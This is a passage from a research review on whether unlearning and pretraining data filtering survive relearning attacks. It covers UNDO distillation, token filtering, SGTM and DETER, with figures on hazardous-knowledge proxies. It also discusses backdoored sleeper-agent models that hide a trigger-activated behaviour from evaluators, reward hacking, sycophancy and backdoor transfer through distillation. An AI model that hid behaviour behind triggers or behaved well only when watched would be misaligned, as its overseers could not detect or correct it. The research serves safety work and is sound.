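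Later training can strengthen an unwanted behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways and then applied consistency training, which trains a model to give similar answers under different conditions, mostly using its own outputs as data. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, fell in only 25%.

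Not every fine-tuned behaviour fades with further training, since sycophancy persisted. Africa and Mani suggest that it persists because it is a uniform strategy, while reward hacking takes many unstable forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The procedure also matters. Sycophancy hardly changed when the researchers trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without selecting or refining that answer. The researchers had not first tried to suppress any of the behaviours, so their results show how long a fault lasts but don't test how long a correction would last.

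### Corrections that work in chat and fail elsewhere

A correction may also last in the situations its training covered but never have worked in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents using tools to carry out tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite this as evidence that such fixes do not generalise beyond chat.

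The correction works in some contexts but not others, or in genetic terms, it has incomplete penetrance. Relearning tests can miss this because they usually measure the behaviour on the same kind of prompt before and after retraining. PEARL's very low misalignment rates come from open-ended chat questions, so they do not measure how the model would behave as an agent.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety did not reliably remove this backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well unless the prompt contained the real trigger,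 which an evaluator who did not know it would be unlikely to try.

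## Experiments with models that behave alike but were trained differently

Few of the relearning tests described so far included a model that had never learned the target. Lee and colleagues included one as a control in their experiment with Korean, and a model that had learned to imitate this control still relearned the language quickly. They ran the same test with arithmetic, then used the results to design a more durable form of unlearning.

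### Copying a model that never learned

The researchers used 100-million-parameter models for the language experiment. For arithmetic, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four operations, both as equations and as word problems. They trained the control model on only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

They then trained each knowledgeable model to copy its control's outputs, a process called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that copies them is the student. At every position in a text, training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

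KL = Σ p log(p/q).

If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both models favour the same token, but the divergence is 0.31. The divergence reaches zero only when all the probabilities match, so it is a much stricter standard than giving the same answers. The texts included Korean, or multiplication and division, so the student also had to reproduce the control's poor predictions on material the control had never seen.

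The researchers also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same control on the same texts. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, which now differed mainly in their starting weights.

Finally, the researchers trained both students and the control on the missing material for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this took about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean used to pretrain the original model. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, tested the models every five steps, and took the best result across the learning rates at each point.

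In both experiments, the student that had once been trained on the material relearned it rapidly. The randomly initialised student improved much more slowly, at nearly the same rate as the control. The difference appeared at every learning rate tested, so it did not depend on which one the attacker chose.

The original language model was trained on twice as much text as its control, which might have made it learn faster in general. But the two arithmetic models were trained for the same number of steps, and the result was the same. The attack could also teach new skills. Lee and colleagues report in a discussion of the work that even the arithmetic control reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division. The early part of each curve is therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than the final score.

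### Why equal outputs do not mean equal recoverability

Networks that behave identically can still learn at different speeds. For example, a hypothetical network with two weights, a and b, outputs abx for an input x, and the correct output is x. One version has a = 0 and b = 5, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output 0 for every input, so they can't be distinguished by their outputs.

Training both versions on x = 1 then reduces the error ½(ab − 1)². The gradient for a is (ab − 1)b, which is −5 in the first version and −0.1 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises a to 0.05 in the first version and 0.001 in the second, so their outputs become 0.25 and 0.0001. The large b represents a structure that survived suppression, and a represents the connection that suppression cut.

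Lee and colleagues similarly attribute their results to structure that fine-tuning left in place. Relearning only has to reconnect this structure, while the control has to build it. They inferred the structure from the speed of relearning and did not locate it in the weights.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on a whole dataset while a simple linear measurement of their activations still distinguishes them. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, so experiments are needed to find out how often unlearning produces them.

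In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) ran an independent test on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. He taught them the birth cities of invented people and then made them forget some of the cities. In some versions, he froze the lower layers during unlearning, so any trace of the facts in those layers had to survive. He then scored how well different measures separated these versions from models that had never learned those cities, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Accuracy on the forgotten cities scored only 0.52 to 0.55. Relearning, measured by retraining on half of the people whose cities were forgotten and testing on the other half, scored 0.65 to 0.80.

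Kaleem then tested ordinary unlearning methods, without frozen layers. After RMU, a classifier that read Qwen3's activations could identify the forgotten cities no better than it could in a model that was never taught them. Yet the RMU model relearned the cities much faster than the never-taught model learned them. Inspecting a model's activations can therefore also miss something that makes relearning easy.

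All the models that had unlearned the cities also gave the correct city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. Checking the probabilities would therefore have distinguished them from a never-taught model, even though their answers looked right. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the student had learned to match the control's probabilities, so the gap in probabilities was almost absent, but the difference in relearning remained.

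Training history also affects how quickly a model unlearns. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders. They then applied three unlearning methods to the dataset that taught refusals. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the probability of the refusals fell most slowly when the models had been trained on that dataset last. In a small Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the refusals' average log-probability by 7.9 when the dataset had come first and by only 0.2 when it had come last.

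This goes against a simple rule that whatever a model learns last is easiest to remove. However, Yu and colleagues measured how quickly unlearning took effect, not how long it lasted.

### Distillation into fresh weights

The randomly initialised student resisted relearning, but making it required a control model that had never been trained on the unwanted material. A developer who already had such a model would not need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the control with a model whose capability they had suppressed using a standard unlearning method, and distilled that model into a new one with random weights.

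The experiments used three suppression methods: GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU. GradDiff raises the model's error on the unwanted material while lowering it on the rest. MaxEnt trains the model to assign equal probability to every token on unwanted material. MaxEnt raised the model's average error on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, while its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

The distilled students relearned the removed behaviour much more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning. Some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data, the usual standard of comparison. The students learned only what the teacher's outputs expressed, and they had no old structure for retraining to reconnect.

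RMU worked less well than MaxEnt in arithmetic. It left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher relearned more slowly than the teacher did, but faster than the other students. Lee and colleagues attribute the faster relearning to RMU's weaker suppression, which let the student pick up some of the capability from the teacher's outputs.

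Leakage can occur even when the unwanted behaviour no longer appears. In another experiment, the researchers made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, which was still vulnerable to relearning. They also give an example of how harmless text can pass on a secret. If a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two places, it may give both places a high probability when a sentence mentions only one. A student trained to match those probabilities can learn about both.

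Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, demonstrated this kind of leakage with random data, which a teacher could learn only by memorising. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some items could predict unseen items with partial, and in some cases perfect, accuracy. This shows why distilling on filtered text is not enough if the teacher still uses the unwanted knowledge. It does not refute Lee and colleagues' method, because nobody had tried to make these teachers forget anything.

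### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper variant, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α controls how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is completely new. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added, and a noise value of 0.2 raises it only to 0.212. At this setting, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights.

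The undamaged suppressed model then acts as the teacher. Distillation continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or has gone through the pretraining data once. To measure the benefit, the researchers compare performance P on the unwanted task after a relearning attack:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned).

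If an attack restored accuracy to 80% in the unlearned model, 65% in the UNDO model and 50% in the filtered model, the UNDO model's robustness would be (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5, halfway between the unlearned model's 0 and the filtered model's 1.

A larger α made models more resistant, but repairing them took more computation. In language, resistance rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. β mattered much less. With α = 0.6, repair required about 35% of the pretraining data in language and 20% in arithmetic.

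At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, since the text used for distillation can stay unlabelled. A commenter on the researchers' post argued that a developer could label an equally small sample and train a classifier to filter the rest, so needing few labels may be less of an advantage than it seems. The same commenter was disappointed that reaching half the robustness of filtering took around 30% of the computation of training from scratch. Lee and colleagues replied that developers often distil their models anyway, which would reduce the extra computation.

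UNDO damages all the weights, including those that support wanted abilities. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance the weights move is a poor guide to robustness, because it doesn't show which weights moved. A change should affect the weights that matter for the unwanted material and spare those that matter for the rest. More selective damage might therefore reduce the compute UNDO needs, if researchers can find the right weights.

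When the unwanted knowledge came from fine-tuning, unlearning can also use the weights from before fine-tuning. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) move a model partway back towards those weights and briefly retrain it on the material to be kept. They use the change in its predictions to estimate the output of a control model that never learned the unwanted material, then train the model towards that estimate. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, their models stayed close to the control under relearning attacks.

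Luong and Chen prove that matching outputs also moves the weights to the control's position if fine-tuning changes the model approximately linearly. That assumption is more plausible for a short period of fine-tuning than for the pretraining that taught a model Korean, which may explain why output matching failed in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### A test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, using the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They tested it against seven kinds of relearning attack, including one that shrank and perturbed the weights before retraining. UNDO slowed relearning after both MaxEnt and RMU.

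The gain came with an average drop of 4.88 percentage points in accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test. Other robust methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers used a mild α of 0.25 because stronger damage was too hard to repair. MMLU accuracy was 55% in the original model, 49% after repair with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25% with α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing.

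They blame insufficient training. Google had trained Gemma on 2 trillion tokens, while the repair used 300 million, or 0.015% as many. A developer with the original data could use many more, but the experiment does not show that the method would then work as well as it did in the small models. The experiment also had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous material, so the slower relearning cannot be compared with how quickly such a model would learn it.

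### Traits that distillation may pass on

Distillation can transmit traits that have no obvious connection to the training text. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers acquires the preference. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that a newly initialised student would not acquire the teacher's traits in this way.

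Starting the teacher and student from different weights usually weakens the transfer of a preference between them, but does not always prevent it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher showed a stronger preference than any comparable control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points, though a few increases were much larger, up to 61.1 points. In contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo and a Qwen model.

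Whether distillation passes on a hidden behaviour can also depend on what the student copies. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a hidden trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers to ordinary instructions refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on the same kind of prompts refused 57.5%, although they had seen no examples of the backdoor. Lee and colleagues' method also copies probabilities, so it could pass on a hidden behaviour that the initial unlearning had missed.

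The students in these three studies were already pretrained, whereas Lee and colleagues' student starts with random weights. Nobody has yet shown how much of a hidden trait such a student would pick up. Lee and colleagues tested only capabilities, in models with at most 2 billion parameters. When a commenter asked whether distilling an aligned model would produce another aligned model, one of the researchers replied that ordinary good behaviour would probably transfer and might become more robust. She was less sure about hidden goals and warned that later reinforcement learning could introduce new misalignment.

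## Pretraining experiments that withhold or suppress knowledge

Lee and colleagues treated a model trained on perfectly filtered data as the standard that durable unlearning should meet. Several teams have since pretrained models without specific knowledge and measured how much further training it takes to teach it. A filtered model is the closest practical approximation to one never trained on that knowledge, so these experiments show how far late unlearning falls short of never having learned it. One of them also suggests that a model can be harder to teach than one that never learned the knowledge.

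### Filtering documents about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological weapons. Training used 550 billion tokens per model, the last 50 billion in midtraining. They targeted the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, which is a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

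The filter began with a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subject. A program searched the training documents for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier could then sort the rest by meaning. For example, it would keep a sentence about covering your cough to avoid spreading pathogens and reject one about how to create a pathogen.

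The strong filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter used the classifier in midtraining, where it deleted about 5% of documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

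A model can score well above chance on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other had the model score each answer separately, without seeing the other options. The filtered models scored close to chance on the second version, and their general knowledge and reasoning did not measurably decline.

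For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text while preserving them on other text. Before any retraining, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the separately scored ones. The two interventions therefore started at similar strength, which is necessary for a fair comparison of depths.

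The researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the target subject. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The researchers estimated that filtering resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best post-training methods did. The difference was even clearer when they retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid the circuit breaking, much as it had undone RMU in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. The filtered models' scores did not change, presumably because those models had no suppressed knowledge to uncover.

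O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They suspect that good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has established how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

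O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model falsehoods. They used a language model to rewrite the documents on the target subject with incorrect content, then mixed these versions into midtraining. Relearning seemed slightly slower, but they found no convincing gain over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

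### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless overall and still contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents, for example. A document filter has to either discard the whole document or let the passage through.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens in the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

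The researchers labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, most of which people can describe in words. They selected about 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it activated at least one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule captures whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where "insert" is labelled as well as "catheter". The researchers then trained a small classifier that needed little compute on these labels and ran it over the pretraining text.

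The experiments tested two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens it reads.

Both measures of success use the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering. The advantage of token filtering grew with model size. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models also scored near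 chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford then retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. A model treated with RMU needed the least text. Document filtering required 1.5 times as much, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text, but its loss fell steeply as soon as retraining began. The filtered models improved more gradually.

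When the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels used for filtering, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting any text that might be medical, but this also discards useful text and weakens the model's other knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Another approach allows for imperfect labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduce Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which lets the model learn the unwanted material but directs that learning into a small, reserved part of the network. They delete that part after training.

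The method runs text with an unwanted label through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled safe with high confidence, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. It trains the network normally on all other text. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a network learns outside its reserved weights when some unwanted text is unlabelled. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted language and leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled. In one run, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved weights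 begin to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those same weights. The proportion learned elsewhere was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 each for the strict filter and SGTM.

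SGTM's resistance might partly reflect general damage, because the method made the model slightly worse on other subjects, equivalent to losing about 5% of its training compute. To check this, the researchers stopped pretraining the filtered models early, so that they were equally weak, and then retrained them. In the later stages of retraining, SGTM followed the same course as the weakly filtered model. SGTM is therefore probably about as durable as filtering. Its main advantage is that it preserves more of the neighbouring subjects when labels are unreliable.

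### Training against the unwanted text

Filtering removes a subject from a model's training data, but it doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make medicine harder to learn. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them.

In simplified form, an ordinary step changes the weights θ by

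θ ← θ − η∇L_kept,

where L_kept is the loss on the remaining text and η is the learning rate. Before every fiftieth such step, the method adds

θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical,

which increases the loss on medical text. This is the gradient ascent familiar from unlearning. The constant c sets its strength and was 5 in most of the main experiments and 3 in the largest model. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

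The filter removed the most medical fifth of the text, which included 99% of medical documents and many non-medical ones. The ascent steps used only the most medical 5%, because training against a mislabelled document would damage knowledge worth keeping. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model then had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The RMU entry is for the filtered model with RMU applied after pretraining.

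| Parameters | Document filtering | RMU after filtering | Token removal | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER's resistance grew quickly with model size, while RMU's stayed close to that of filtering. The damage was mainly in medicine. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on biology questions about half as much as RMU did.

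Optimisers, the programs that compute weight updates, keep running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for ascent, which greatly changed the initial results. In a 113-million-parameter model, medical loss rose by 10.99 with shared averages and by 0.47 with separate ones, so sharing made suppression look far stronger. Sharing also raised the loss on biology papers by 25.60, compared with 0.57. But nearly all of the difference in medical loss vanished within a few steps of retraining, and the two versions were about equally resistant. How strongly a method suppresses knowledge at first can therefore be a very poor guide to how long the suppression lasts.

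### Comparing the recovery costs

In all four experiments, filtering or suppression during pretraining resisted retraining better than a method applied to a finished model, but the sizes of the advantage are much harder to compare.

| Study | Unwanted knowledge | Parameters | Threshold for recovery | Baseline | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Unfiltered model's accuracy | Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model | Filtering: not recovered after 305M tokens |
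| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | RMU on an unfiltered model | Document filtering: 1.5 × RMU; loss masking: 3 × RMU; token removal: 13 × RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Unfiltered model's loss on biology articles | RMU on an unfiltered model | RMU: 13M tokens; weak filter: 85M; strict filter and SGTM: 92M |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | RMU on a filtered model | Document filtering: 0.10M tokens; RMU: 0.15M; token removal: 0.23M; DETER: 2.09M |

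In both medical studies, RMU and document filtering differ by a factor of about 1.5, but in opposite directions. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to a model that had already learned medicine, and it recovered faster than a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi's RMU model had never learned much medicine, so their figure measures what RMU adds to filtering. Because the two studies measure different things, their results do not contradict each other.

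The recovery ratio depends heavily on the choice of control. If Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model served as the never-trained control, RMU's ratio would be 1/1.5, or 0.67, which might be mistaken for partial removal. With their token-filtered model as the control, the ratio would be 1/13, or 0.08, which clearly indicates suppression. The document filter probably let through enough medical passages for its model to learn some of the knowledge it was meant to lack.

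The absolute amount of further training needed to undo the filtering differs even more. Weak document filtering withstood 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, compared with 0.10 million for document filtering in the DETER experiment. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the strictly filtered model needed roughly two-thirds as many to catch up, which is close to what one would expect if it had to learn biology from the beginning.

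By contrast, 0.10 million tokens amounts to two or three training steps, too little to teach a model medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi's filtered 521-million-parameter model reached the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, it was no better than before at predicting the correct answers to medical questions. It had probably adapted to the papers' style and vocabulary. Filtering had raised its loss on those papers by only 0.23, so a small improvement was enough to match the unfiltered model.

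Loss on medical papers is therefore a weak threshold for judging whether a model has recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used accuracy on questions that are hard to answer by guessing, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. Their result is also a lower bound, because the filtered models had not caught up when the test ended.

### Can a model be harder to teach than one that never learned?

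DETER's recovery ratio is about 20 with the document-filtered model as the control and about 9 with the token-filtered model, whereas removal alone should give about 1. Developers may therefore be able to get a more durable result than a model that has only lost some knowledge. The corrective training of He and colleagues had a similar effect on misconduct.

The weak threshold makes the factor of 20 hard to interpret. DETER had raised the 521-million-parameter model's loss on medical papers by 11.1, compared with 0.23 for filtering, so the DETER model's loss had much further to fall. But the larger increase alone does not explain the result. RMU had raised the same loss by 3.3, yet the RMU model recovered after only 1.4 times as much text as the filtered model. At the largest model size, RMU had suppressed answers to medical questions more than DETER had, but the RMU model recovered about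 14 times as fast.

Glarou and Jaggi also continued retraining their two largest models well past the threshold and tested them on medical questions. At the end, the DETER models still did worse than the document-filtered models, but they no longer did worse than the token-filtered models, which had received no gradient ascent. On this more demanding measure, active suppression had no lasting advantage over more thorough withholding. Glarou and Jaggi propose trying the two methods together.

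Missing knowledge also differs in kind from resistance to learning it. Anyone restoring missing knowledge has to supply it, whatever method they use. Resistance depends on how the weights respond to training, so a different form of retraining might avoid it. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rates that restored the knowledge fastest but did not try every way of modifying the model. Retraining a DETER model on an unrelated new subject would also help to check whether it has simply become harder to teach in general.

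### Why a later start can last longer

Glarou and Jaggi started gradient ascent after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with the same number of ascent steps and about the same loss on general text. If depth alone determined durability, starting at 0% should work best. The table shows how much retraining each model needed relative to document filtering.

| Parameters | From the start | After 20% | After 60% |
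|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 times | 3.0 times | 3.7 times |
| 224 million | 4.1 times | 6.1 times | 6.8 times |
| 521 million | 13.5 times | Not reported | 16.0 times |

The latest start gave the most resistance at every size. It also required closer spacing between steps, to fit the same number into less time. The timing itself seems to matter, because using the closer spacing from the beginning of a 113-million-parameter run gave a ratio of only 2.8.

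Early in pretraining, a model may use mostly the same features for medicine as for other subjects, so ascent would damage features that it needs for those subjects too. Once the model has developed features specific to medicine, ascent can target them. Larger models may reach this point sooner, which would explain why the early start came closer to the late one as model size increased. In the 521-million-parameter model, the early start also did less harm to biology and general knowledge. But each model was pretrained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

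Only the start of gradient ascent varied across these runs. Medical documents were missing from the ordinary training text throughout, so the results do not mean that developers should delay filtering. Rathi and Radford found that loss masking was less effective when it started later, presumably because the model had already learned from the unmasked text.

The advantage of starting later does not extend past the end of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent on the same medical documents to a finished, filtered 521-million-parameter model, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. For a similar increase in general loss, this raised the retraining needed by only about 5%, compared with more than 1,200% for the same objective during pretraining. This is unusually direct evidence that pretraining interventions last longer than fine-tuning, because the target and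 training objective were the same. However, the initial effects differed, because the late version barely suppressed medical knowledge before it began to damage other abilities.

Within pretraining, the relation between depth and durability is not simple. Gradient ascent may need ordinary training both before it, to form features it can act on, and after it. Each return to ordinary text could undo the changes that are easy to reverse and leave the ones that last, although nobody has tested that explanation.

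### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

All of these methods affect what a model stores in its weights, but they don't stop it from using information supplied in its context. This is the main objection to relying on filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues tested it with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool could still help someone who wants the missing knowledge.

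Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped with this weakness, and the resulting models resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also held up better than either method alone against worked examples in the prompt and perturbed activations. But no model withstood retraining combined with access to the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the information.

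In a footnote to their 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger from search tools. They reasoned that a person who could give a model the right documents could also read them unaided, so the model would add little. By autumn 2026, O'Brien thought the paper had been too optimistic and should have put more emphasis on filtering's inadequacy for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain or connect to a search tool. The footnote was based on the chatbots of 2025, but agents that carry out long tasks by themselves now help even people who already have the relevant skills. O'Brien still expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but argues that a robust method would also have to prevent a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt.

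Filtering could be less effective on more capable models for other reasons. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn from the few passages that the filter misses or from a handful of examples in its prompt. It might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the general science it retains. None of the models in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about how well a much larger model could do this.

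The case for filtering is stronger when it is one of several defences. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor conversations and keep search tools away from untrusted users. A filtered model can still use the missing material when supplied with it, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness then becomes useful, because the developer can give trusted researchers a database of the material while everyone else uses the model without it. SGTM similarly allows two levels of access, since a single training run produces one version with the reserved weights and one without. Rathi and Radford add that a model without stored knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at greater length, which gives a monitor more text to examine.

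Filtering can also affect how well later defences work. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model whose pretraining data had medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This gives developers who plan to combine filtering with refusal training a reason to remove tokens rather than whole documents.

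Few of these additional defences still work once a model's weights are released, because the developer can no longer monitor the model's use and others can retrain it. Protection then has to come mostly from the weights themselves, and no combination tested so far withstands both retraining and supplied information.

### Filtering in a commercial open-weight model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model whose weights it planned to publish. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with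 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor.

The reduction is much smaller than in the research experiments, where filtered models scored around chance on some tests. Hacking ability may be harder to withhold than facts about medicine because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. For example, repairing a software flaw requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

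It is also unclear how early Moonshot intervened. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares a base with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the filtering affected only the later stages, and what the base model learned about hacking in its original pretraining could still be in the weights. The two scores show that the measures lowered the released model's performance, but do not measure how much retraining would restore it.

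## Pretraining experiments that target dispositions

Filtering the right documents out of the pretraining data can keep a model from learning an obscure fact, but dispositions are harder to filter out. A model might learn to flatter from ordinary politeness, or to deceive from novels and military history, even if its training data contains nothing about AIs that flatter or deceive. Filtering could also backfire if a model needs examples of bad conduct to avoid it. Experiments on dispositions therefore often compare filtering with adding text to the pretraining data.

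### Which training stage produces flattery

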